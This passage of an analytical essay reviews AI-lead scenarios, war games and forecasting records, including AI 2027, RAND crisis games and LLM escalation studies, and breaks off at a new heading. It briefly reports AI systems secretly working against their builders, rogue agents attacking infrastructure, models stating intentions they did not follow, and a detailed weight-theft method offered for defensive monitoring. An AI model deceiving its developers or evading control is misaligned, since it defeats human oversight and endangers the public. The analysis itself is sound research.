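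A decisive lead would also change how a follower catches up. China was able to distil American models because companies sold access to them, and to rent American chips because data-centre operators wanted customers. A leader that kept its best system secret would prevent its rival from distilling it, so the rival would have to rely more on theft and its own discoveries. Waiting would then be much riskier for Beijing than it was after o1.

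The restricted models of 2026 are a small test of how much secrecy helps. If China's lag stays within its range since 2023, a Chinese model should match Astra's general capabilities between January and November 2027. A longer delay would suggest that withholding technology works better than it used to, or that American progress has sped up. It would also give Chinese leaders a reason to reconsider how long they can safely wait.

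## Written scenarios of an AI lead

Governments have only dealt with AI leads of a few months, so anyone asking how a rival would react to a decisive lead has to imagine it. Several groups have written scenarios of this. Some of the scenarios include dates, so readers can check parts of them against what happened.

### How authors build a scenario

A scenario writer first chooses the drivers, the uncertain factors that seem to matter most, such as how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. The writer then picks a starting point, usually the present, and adds one consequence at a time by asking what each company and government would do next. The writer can follow a single path or change the drivers to produce several.

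The best-known scenario that follows a single path is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They wrote it one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the full draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their first ending was a catastrophe, so they wrote a more hopeful one that branches off in October 2027.

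The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, but its authors never expected the whole story to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that they accepted this to give people a specific hypothesis to examine. The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later.

People who write sets of contrasting futures usually want to prepare governments for outcomes they might otherwise ignore. In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) present eight scenarios. They built these by combining two factors, whether one actor or several develop AGI and who gains power from it, then revised their drafts after trying them out on 26 experts. They chose outcomes with large effects over probable ones. *Advanced AI Possible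 Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each.

Authors can also use backcasting, in which they start from a future that people want and work out how people could reach it. RAND and the Long Run Institute combined backcasting with historical cases at a workshop in June 2024 (RAND, 2025). The method may help with planning, but the resulting scenarios aren't forecasts, because authors choose them for their good endings.

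A single scenario has the advantage of being easier to prove wrong than a set of them. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios by CFG, a shortage of data limits AI progress by 2026. That didn't happen, but it's hard to call the whole set a failure because it includes four other scenarios.

### Four chains from capability to response

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has two scenarios. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it hasn't, and China is nearly level. In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes supposes that AGI exists or is imminent and works out what choices each government would then face, rather than telling a story.

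The table marks a link as argued if the authors give reasons or evidence for it and as assumed if they mostly just state it.

| Link | *AI 2027* | Anthropic, large American lead | Pavel and colleagues, "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gains the capability | AI automates AI research during 2027 (argued) | Chip controls and action against distillation produce the lead (argued) | The United States has a growing lead (assumed) | AGI exists or is imminent (assumed) |
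| Its state gains usable power | The Pentagon gains an advantage in cyberwarfare (partly argued) | Wide adoption brings growth and better cyber defences (mostly assumed) | The lead strengthens the US military and economy (assumed) | The state must find cost-effective uses and may fail (argued) |
| The rival notices | Chinese spies inside the company report on its models (assumed) | Not covered | China fears permanent decline (argued from Japan in 1941) | Difficult if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight (argued) |
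| The rival responds | China pools its computing, steals a model and considers attacking Taiwan (theft argued, decisions assumed) | China stays behind and has more reason to cooperate (assumed) | China may use or threaten force over Taiwan (argued from past cases) | Depends on how close each side is to AGI (left open) |
| Third states adjust | Allies get little access and later demand a pause (assumed) | More countries side with the United States (assumed) | Not covered | Mainly covered as advice to Washington |

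In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The technical steps in the scenario have the most support. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and they describe the theft of OpenBrain's model in detail. The thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and take roughly 4% of the model file from each, all in less than two hours.

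Much less evidence supports the political decisions in AI 2027. China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, commits to an all-out AI effort in mid-2026. The American president answers the theft with cyberattacks, which fail, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, while Chinese proposals for arms control get nowhere. These choices are plausible, but so are others. They may have come from the tabletop exercises, though AI 2027 doesn't report how often the players chose the same way.

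By that August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But AI has made OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster than people could manage alone, and DeepCent's only 10 times faster. At those rates DeepCent needs five months to repeat what OpenBrain does in two, so even this short lag greatly alarms Beijing.

AI 2027 says that the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. If that progress took five years, a rival six months behind would trail by a tenth of the transition. If it took ten weeks, the leader would finish the transition before that rival started it. A scenario that follows a single path can show only one of these cases.

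Most of the scenario writers come from AI safety research or advocacy, so they have a reason to choose an alarming story. They have also staked their reputations on its accuracy, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

Anthropic's interest is more direct, since it competes with Chinese companies. It asks for tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and promotion of American AI exports, all of which would probably help its business. Its evidence about hardware is still fairly strong. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

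The scenarios are weakest on China's response. In the one with a large American lead, China doesn't withhold minerals, sabotage anything or threaten Taiwan. Anthropic simply asserts that an overwhelming advantage deters aggression, whereas in the bargaining models a large and lasting shift in power gives a declining state a reason to attack. When Washington adopted one of the measures Anthropic wanted, the November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad, China threatened retaliation the next day. Anthropic also leaves out the obvious possibilities that China could catch up despite tight controls or fall behind despite loose ones. Readers can't tell from the two scenarios whether the policy makes the difference, because each policy is paired with only one outcome.

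Pavel and colleagues come closest to showing how much the outcome depends on the rival's response. In their scenario "The New '90s", the United States gets more than a year ahead, perhaps by denying China chips, and nobody can challenge it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the United States also has a growing lead and denies China chips, but Chinese leaders fear economic strangulation, as Japan's did before Pearl Harbor, and might move against Taiwan. Nearly the same situation could therefore lead to American primacy or to war. Pavel and colleagues also give reasons for restraint, mainly China's nuclear weapons and its trade, but no probabilities. They acknowledge interviewing mostly AI experts, who may have neglected non-technical factors. RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income, so no outside client commissioned it.

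Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. *AI 2027* portrays China quite differently.

### How *AI 2027* has fared on capabilities

The AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

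The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. A simple average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders averaged by category instead, so that computing wouldn't dominate, and got 58% to 66%. That choice made their own scenario look worse, which is somewhat reassuring about their honesty.

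| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |

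The coding result may partly reflect a flawed benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct answers. AI's effect on the speed of research was also well below the forecast, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with. One of the graders later added, in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation had roughly caught up.

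If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they shift the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Critics have concentrated on the forecasting model behind the story. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal argued that much of the result came from an assumption, backed by little evidence, that progress would keep accelerating. He also found that a graph the forecasters had published didn't match their model. They later replaced it, and in July 2025 they moved their median date back by a year and a half. Whether AI progress is on schedule depends on which curve one uses, since the length of coding tasks that AI can complete has advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical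 curve from the model but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty one.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI ever stronger means of attack while hardly improving anyone else's defences. If he is right, the leader's advantage over a slightly weaker rival would be much smaller than the scenario suggests.

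*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, instead predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks wrong after Mythos and after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. People will probably keep arguing about the second because they disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

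### Its predictions about governments

The February grading covered only 2025, and China's part of the story begins in mid-2026. Nobody has graded that part as carefully, but several of its predictions can be compared with events up to November 2026.

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing | Mid-2026 | Segal's figure for May 2025 was 15% | Roughly right |
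| China's best company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months | Right |
| China's leader commits fully to the race and starts nationalising AI research | Mid-2026 | CNAS finds AGI isn't yet Beijing's guiding aim, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and others still compete | Wrong so far |
| Over 80% of China's new AI chips go to one guarded site | Mid-2026 | Chinese companies rent chips in several other countries | Probably wrong so far |
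| The Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | It announced awards to four companies in July 2025 | Right, but early and less concentrated |
| The leading company withholds its best model from the public | January 2027 | Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 | Right, but nine months early |
| China steals a leading model's weights | February 2027 | The known copying has been through distillation | Not yet due |
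| Britain's AI Security Institute has no access to the best model | May 2027 | It tested Astra before release | Not yet due, but unlike events so far |
| Washington rebuffs Chinese proposals for an arms control treaty | August 2027 | The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Not yet due |

The two mid-2026 predictions that held up describe conditions that already existed when the scenario came out in April 2025, while the two that look wrong required China's leader to change course. The scenario also leaves out some of the most important events, including China's restrictions on mineral exports, Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China, and China's reluctance to buy them.

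Some of the scenario's events could be late because AI capabilities are behind its schedule. This is a reasonable explanation, since governments presumably respond to what AI can do and not to the calendar. If events slip at the same rate as capabilities, something due 14 months after publication arrives after about 21 months. China's change of course would then come in early 2027, and the theft in February 2028. But the Pentagon's contracts and the withheld model came early, so the political events aren't all slipping at the same rate. If a forecaster may delay whichever events haven't happened yet, it becomes very hard to prove the forecast wrong.

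### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of the trust in *AI 2027* comes from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. The record is impressive, though Alexander isn't a neutral judge of it because he helped write *AI 2027*.

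Most of the successful predictions are about technology. Kokotajlo foresaw that models would reason step by step in text, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each one, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He expected AI to take until 2025 to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation, but it did so in late 2022. Some of these views may have been fairly common among the few people who followed language models closely in 2021, but hardly anyone else held them.

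There are far fewer political predictions to check. Kokotajlo deserves credit for predicting sweeping American controls on chip exports to China, but he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in October 2022. A Chinese company that trusted his date would have started stockpiling chips about 20 months too late. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that mostly didn't happen.

The controls were also a decision by the leading state, so he could predict them without predicting how China would respond, which is the hardest link in a cascade. One good political prediction with the wrong date is weak evidence about anyone's ability to forecast that link, however good they are at forecasting AI. People also remember this scenario because it did well. A fair test would cover all the comparable scenarios from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

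### Uses of a scenario that doesn't come true

A detailed scenario can be useful even if its main events never happen. To describe China stealing a model, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to work out how many servers the thieves would need and how slowly each would have to leak data to avoid notice. A security team can use these details to look for small, simultaneous transfers from many machines, whoever the thief is.

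Governments can also use scenarios to decide what to watch. Pavel and colleagues borrow from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and then choose signposts, events that would warn them if an assumption were failing. "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" both assume that cutting off chips can hold China back. If China's lag doesn't grow in the year or two after the limits on renting chips, both scenarios become less believable, and officials could start to prepare for a world in which several countries have AGI.

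The AI Futures Project compares real events with its scenario, estimates how fast they are moving relative to it, and adjusts its forecasts. This works for measures that change gradually, such as revenue or test scores, but it works badly for a decision to nationalise an industry. A government partway to such a decision may look exactly like one that will never take it.

Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a Chinese article about *AI 2027* appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper on 4 April 2025, the day after the scenario came out, under a headline about a "doomsday timeline". The analysis found only one full Chinese translation, which had 105 views. An official in Beijing who read the scenario's account of American plans to bomb Chinese data centres might become more interested in talks, or more afraid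 of waiting. If a warning leads governments to avoid the danger, the scenario was useful even though its prediction was wrong. But an author could say this of any failed prediction, so the claim needs evidence that somebody read the scenario and acted differently because of it.

In a written scenario, the same few people choose both China's and America's moves. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In such an exercise, different people could play the two governments, and the side playing China could do something the organisers hadn't thought of.

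## War games and computer simulations

In a war game, different people play each government, and a referee decides what their choices lead to. The Prussian army used such games to train officers in the 1820s. Most games about AI are tabletop exercises, which take a few hours and need little more than a room, briefing papers and a referee.

### How a game produces a result

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to advanced AI, developed by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Four teams play two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Teams choose their moves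 without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep them secret. The facilitator then decides the outcome of all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and tells the players what has happened.

If the Chinese team tries to steal an American company's model, the facilitator has to decide whether the theft works, how much it helps, and whether the Americans find out. One facilitator might rule that China has caught up, and another that it lacks the chips to run what it stole. The same move would then lead to very different games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators varied in how they handled matters such as the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system.

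The designers make larger choices before play begins. In Intelligence Rising, they put radically transformative AI, the most advanced kind in the game, on the technology tree for teams to reach. They allow only two policy actions a turn to limit how much leaders can attend to. None of the four teams plays Taiwan or the Netherlands, so the facilitator also has to imagine how third states would react, if someone raises the question.

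Some organisers replace the lone facilitator with fixed rules or with a panel of referees, known as a white cell. This makes the rulings more consistent, but they could still be systematically wrong, since nobody has data on how well a superpower's hackers would do against a company guarded by better AI than theirs.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. Companies typically sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Taiwan came up often but rarely settled the outcome, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping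 it. When a game ended well, the rivals had almost always coordinated. Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

These players attacked more readily than Burdette and Demelash expect real governments to, and the game may have encouraged this. Players who start a war don't lose real cities. The game also has victory conditions and a last turn, and players face no consequences for an attack after it ends.

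The simultaneous finishes suggest that a leader wouldn't stay far ahead for long. But this result probably depends on how much research each step of the tree requires. If the designers had made each advance greatly speed up the next, one team would presumably have pulled far ahead more often.

The evidence also comes mostly from the facilitators' memories. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, and the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They listed their impressions separately before combining them, which helps, but they had been exchanging lessons for years.

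The players were also unusual. Most already knew a good deal about AI, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Of the 35 games played at least partly in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that, in the games, China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States about reducing risks. This may mainly reflect how British and American players imagine China.

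### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors used tabletop exercises to help them write *AI 2027*, rather than to study the players. One participant usually plays the AI systems, which may secretly be working against the company that built them. This is useful because a game in which the players represent only human organisations can't produce a crisis where the leading state loses control of its own technology. However, the exercises usually start when AI is already advancing very fast, so they can't show whether progress would stall before then.

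### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND has tried to make its games short enough to repeat with many groups. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes their format. For two hours, between ten and 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers, or sometimes themselves, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and they recommend a course of action. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Note-takers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had. Girven, one of the organisers, described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

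The scenario closest to a decisive lead is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. American intelligence first reports that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government it has already built AGI and asks for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that the players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively and bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

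Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about the same question, and in a real crisis a president's advisers might be debating it for the first time with only days to decide. Players in the exercise also wanted a quick way to check whether a company's claim to have AGI was true, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data, an option that strategists rarely discuss.

Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots. RAND's staff decide China's actions before the players arrive, so the six runs are evidence about how Americans might respond to a Chinese bid for AGI, but not about how China would respond to an American one.

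In Robot Insurgency, a game RAND ran four times, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. Players who considered China the likely attacker called it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was to blame, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks, and they couldn't seek that help while moving against China. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

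So a government could start a war with a rival over something the rival hadn't done, whatever the size of anyone's AI lead. The scenario seems more plausible since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to that September is meant for such a case. The players also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attack might have compromised.

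Robot Insurgency's players were generally closer to real decision-makers than those in most games. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places that Smith and colleagues list across the four runs, but in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

### Games as experiments

Organisers can test whether one detail of a game matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes its attempt to do this in 2023. Twenty-nine people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played a nuclear-armed state whose small ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. The countries were fictional, to discourage players from acting out their opinions of China. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which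 knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces. Each player then chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options.

In the first round, the two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. That conclusion seems too strong, because with 14 or 15 players in a group, a statistical test could reliably detect only very large differences. If a quarter of one group chose some option, about three-quarters of the other would have to choose it for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment also couldn't show how a large AI lead would affect a crisis, because the groups differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, not in how good that AI was.

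The players' discussions are more informative. The group that didn't know about the rival's AI put more effort into diplomacy, partly to learn about it. The other group worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack, but expected direct contact between leaders to reduce the danger. CSIS concluded that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only after fighting has begun.

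The rival was also scripted to escalate in every round, whatever the players did. This gave everyone the same crisis, as an experiment requires, but it meant that restraint could never prevent escalation.

Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution ran a larger experiment on AI in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, describes how 214 national security experts played American advisers and language models then played the same game. The models broadly agreed with the human teams but differed significantly on particular actions, and they could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked a model to write out a team's discussion before deciding, its imaginary advisers agreed with one another in what the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths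 did not significantly change the model's choices.

A model that gives every adviser the same opinions is a poor substitute for people. The RAND games were useful largely because the players disagreed, and Soviet policy on missile defence changed as different factions gained influence. Such a model would miss both the disagreements and the changes in influence. The models in this experiment are now old, though, and newer ones may represent differences of opinion better.

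### Language models as players

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study of games with no human players, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, while another language model acted as referee. All five models tested tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict, and on rare occasions some used nuclear weapons. The five were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

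In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes announced intentions that they didn't follow. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model gave in to its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

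Real leaders have behaved very differently. Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models therefore seem least like people when deciding whether to back down, which is the decision that matters most here. One could object that human players also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than governments do. Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Payne argues that such simulations are valuable only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

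The rules also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. An analyst whose game included a deadline would therefore have found the model more alarming.

Organisers can also combine human players with AI models. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington during a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and an AI agent played Beijing. Its makers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side had to divide a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports and railways. Such an agent may well imitate China's past behaviour better than an American volunteer. But China has never faced a rival with a decisive AI lead, so its past operations may be a poor guide to what it would do.

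### The SIGMA games of 1964

The best way to test whether war games predict anything is to compare them with real events. In April and September 1964, before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, the Joint Chiefs of Staff held two games about such a campaign, SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64 (discussed in Harold Ford, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, 1998). In the April game, the team playing North Vietnam responded to American bombing by escalating the war in the South. The American team eventually had to choose between a wider war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would badly damage American prestige. The September game also suggested that bombing wouldn't make North Vietnam give up.

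The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and its first ground combat units landed that month. North Vietnam didn't give up, and the United States spent years facing roughly the same choice as the players in the April game.

This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that war games can predict events. A worthless method would be right about half the time on whether bombing would break North Vietnam's will, so one correct answer can at most double the odds that the method works. The details the games got right add some evidence, but the players may have expected this outcome before the games began. Many American intelligence analysts already doubted that bombing would succeed, and a State Department study had reached a similar conclusion early in 1964 without a game.

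People remember the SIGMA games, like Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, because they turned out to be right, but the Joint Chiefs' staff ran many other political and military games in the 1960s.

The warning did not change the policy either. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, took part in the September game, but five months later he recommended an air campaign of "sustained reprisal".

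### Why the share of runs isn't a probability

A war game begins with events that may never happen, such as the Chinese programme in Two Moonshots, so its results apply only if those events occur. Suppose that the losing side attacked in 30 of 43 games, or about 70%. If the starting situation has a one in five chance of occurring, even a perfectly realistic game would imply only a 14% chance of an attack by that route.

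Running the game more often doesn't help much, because the runs share the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, then n games contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Shared rules, referees and kinds of player could easily produce a correlation of 0.3. In that case 43 games would be worth about 3.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth 3.3. This matters most for language models, which can play thousands of games overnight and produce percentages that look very precise.

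Simulations without players, such as Sytsma's economic model for RAND, have the same limitation. They are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter, because a researcher can change one assumption and run the model again.

War games could directly test whether a longer American lead makes informed people more willing to attack, as the bargaining models imply. An organiser could tell half of the teams playing China that the lead was three months and the other half that it was three years, and have people play the Americans as well. Many of the designers' mistakes would affect both halves alike, so a difference in the number of attacks between the halves would be better evidence than the number in either.

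## The record of geopolitical forecasts

Forecasting tournaments produce thousands of predictions that can be checked, whereas war games seldom produce any. The tournament predictions can be checked because each participant estimates the probability that an event will happen by a stated date. Researchers have run such tournaments on wars, borders, elections and nuclear weapons since the 1980s. Very few of the questions were about chains of events, but the results show how far ahead people can forecast and which kinds of event they forecast best.

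### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance therefore scores:

- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens
- (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will be wrong about one time in ten. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions.

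Besides being well calibrated, a forecaster has to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose 12% of the countries on a list go on to acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who gives every country a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish Pakistan, which acquired them, from Sweden, which didn't. This forecast repeats the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens, and would score about 0.1. Experts have to beat that score to show that they know something about the particular countries.

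### Experts, amateurs and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they struggled to outperform well-read people from other fields. They also struggled to predict changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators more accurately than base rates did. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain didn't.

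Many people remember the book for the harsher claim that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", which the Long Now Foundation repeats in its summary. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject this reading. They say the book showed that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the question. The book also found that people who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This finding is relevant to the debate over an AI lead, which has confident theories of both deterrence and dominance.

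Tetlock then co-led the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of which had answers within a year. The project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy held up in later years, so it wasn't just luck. Tetlock and colleagues cite improvements of 8% to 12% from training forecasters and 25% to 40% from selecting superforecasters, though both figures come from short-range questions.

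The publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* advertises that the book's amateur forecasters beat professional analysts with access to classified data. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that much of the gap came from how the Good Judgment Project combined its amateurs' forecasts. When both groups used a prediction market, they did about equally well. That still suggests that secret information helped less than one might expect, at least on questions of this kind.

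### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. Tetlock has since found some evidence that people can. In 1988 he asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to test and declare a nuclear weapon within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists, about a similar list. He also asked the 1997 group 40 questions about secession and border changes, on which nine of them specialized. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers.

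| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: base rate | Borders: others | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These are average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. Proliferation specialists still beat it easily at ten and 25 years. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average 72% chance to the countries that did test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

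Specialist knowledge made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast. If the trend continued, after a little over 50 years border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%.

In 1997, one forecaster said that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed 17 days later, and North Korea tested in 2006. The forecaster thought nationalist feeling would outweigh sanctions in those regions, but that Israel and the United States would make a bomb harder to build in the Middle East.

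Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. But the specialists' advantage didn't come only from easy countries such as Sweden, which any newspaper reader could rule out. It held when the researchers counted only India, Pakistan and North Korea, and when they added countries such as Iran and Libya to these hard cases. The number of events is still small, since the result depends on three countries in one period and Pakistan's tests were a response to India's. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, so the study may underestimate what careful specialists can do.

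The difference between nuclear programmes and border changes is probably more useful than the scores. A nuclear weapons programme takes years, needs particular materials and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, whereas a border can change because one leader decides to invade. The early events in a chain set off by an AI lead look more like a weapons programme, since chips and data centres are hard to hide and take years to build, while a rival's decision to attack looks more like a decision to invade.

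People also find it hard to adjust a probability for a longer period. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. An official who considers a crisis over AI unlikely this year could likewise underestimate the chance of one over the next decade.

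Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. The absence of an attack doesn't show who was right, because 25 years without one are 78% likely if the annual risk is 1% and 28% likely if it is 5%. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, because it penalizes a forecaster much more severely for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

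### Predicting what a rival will decide

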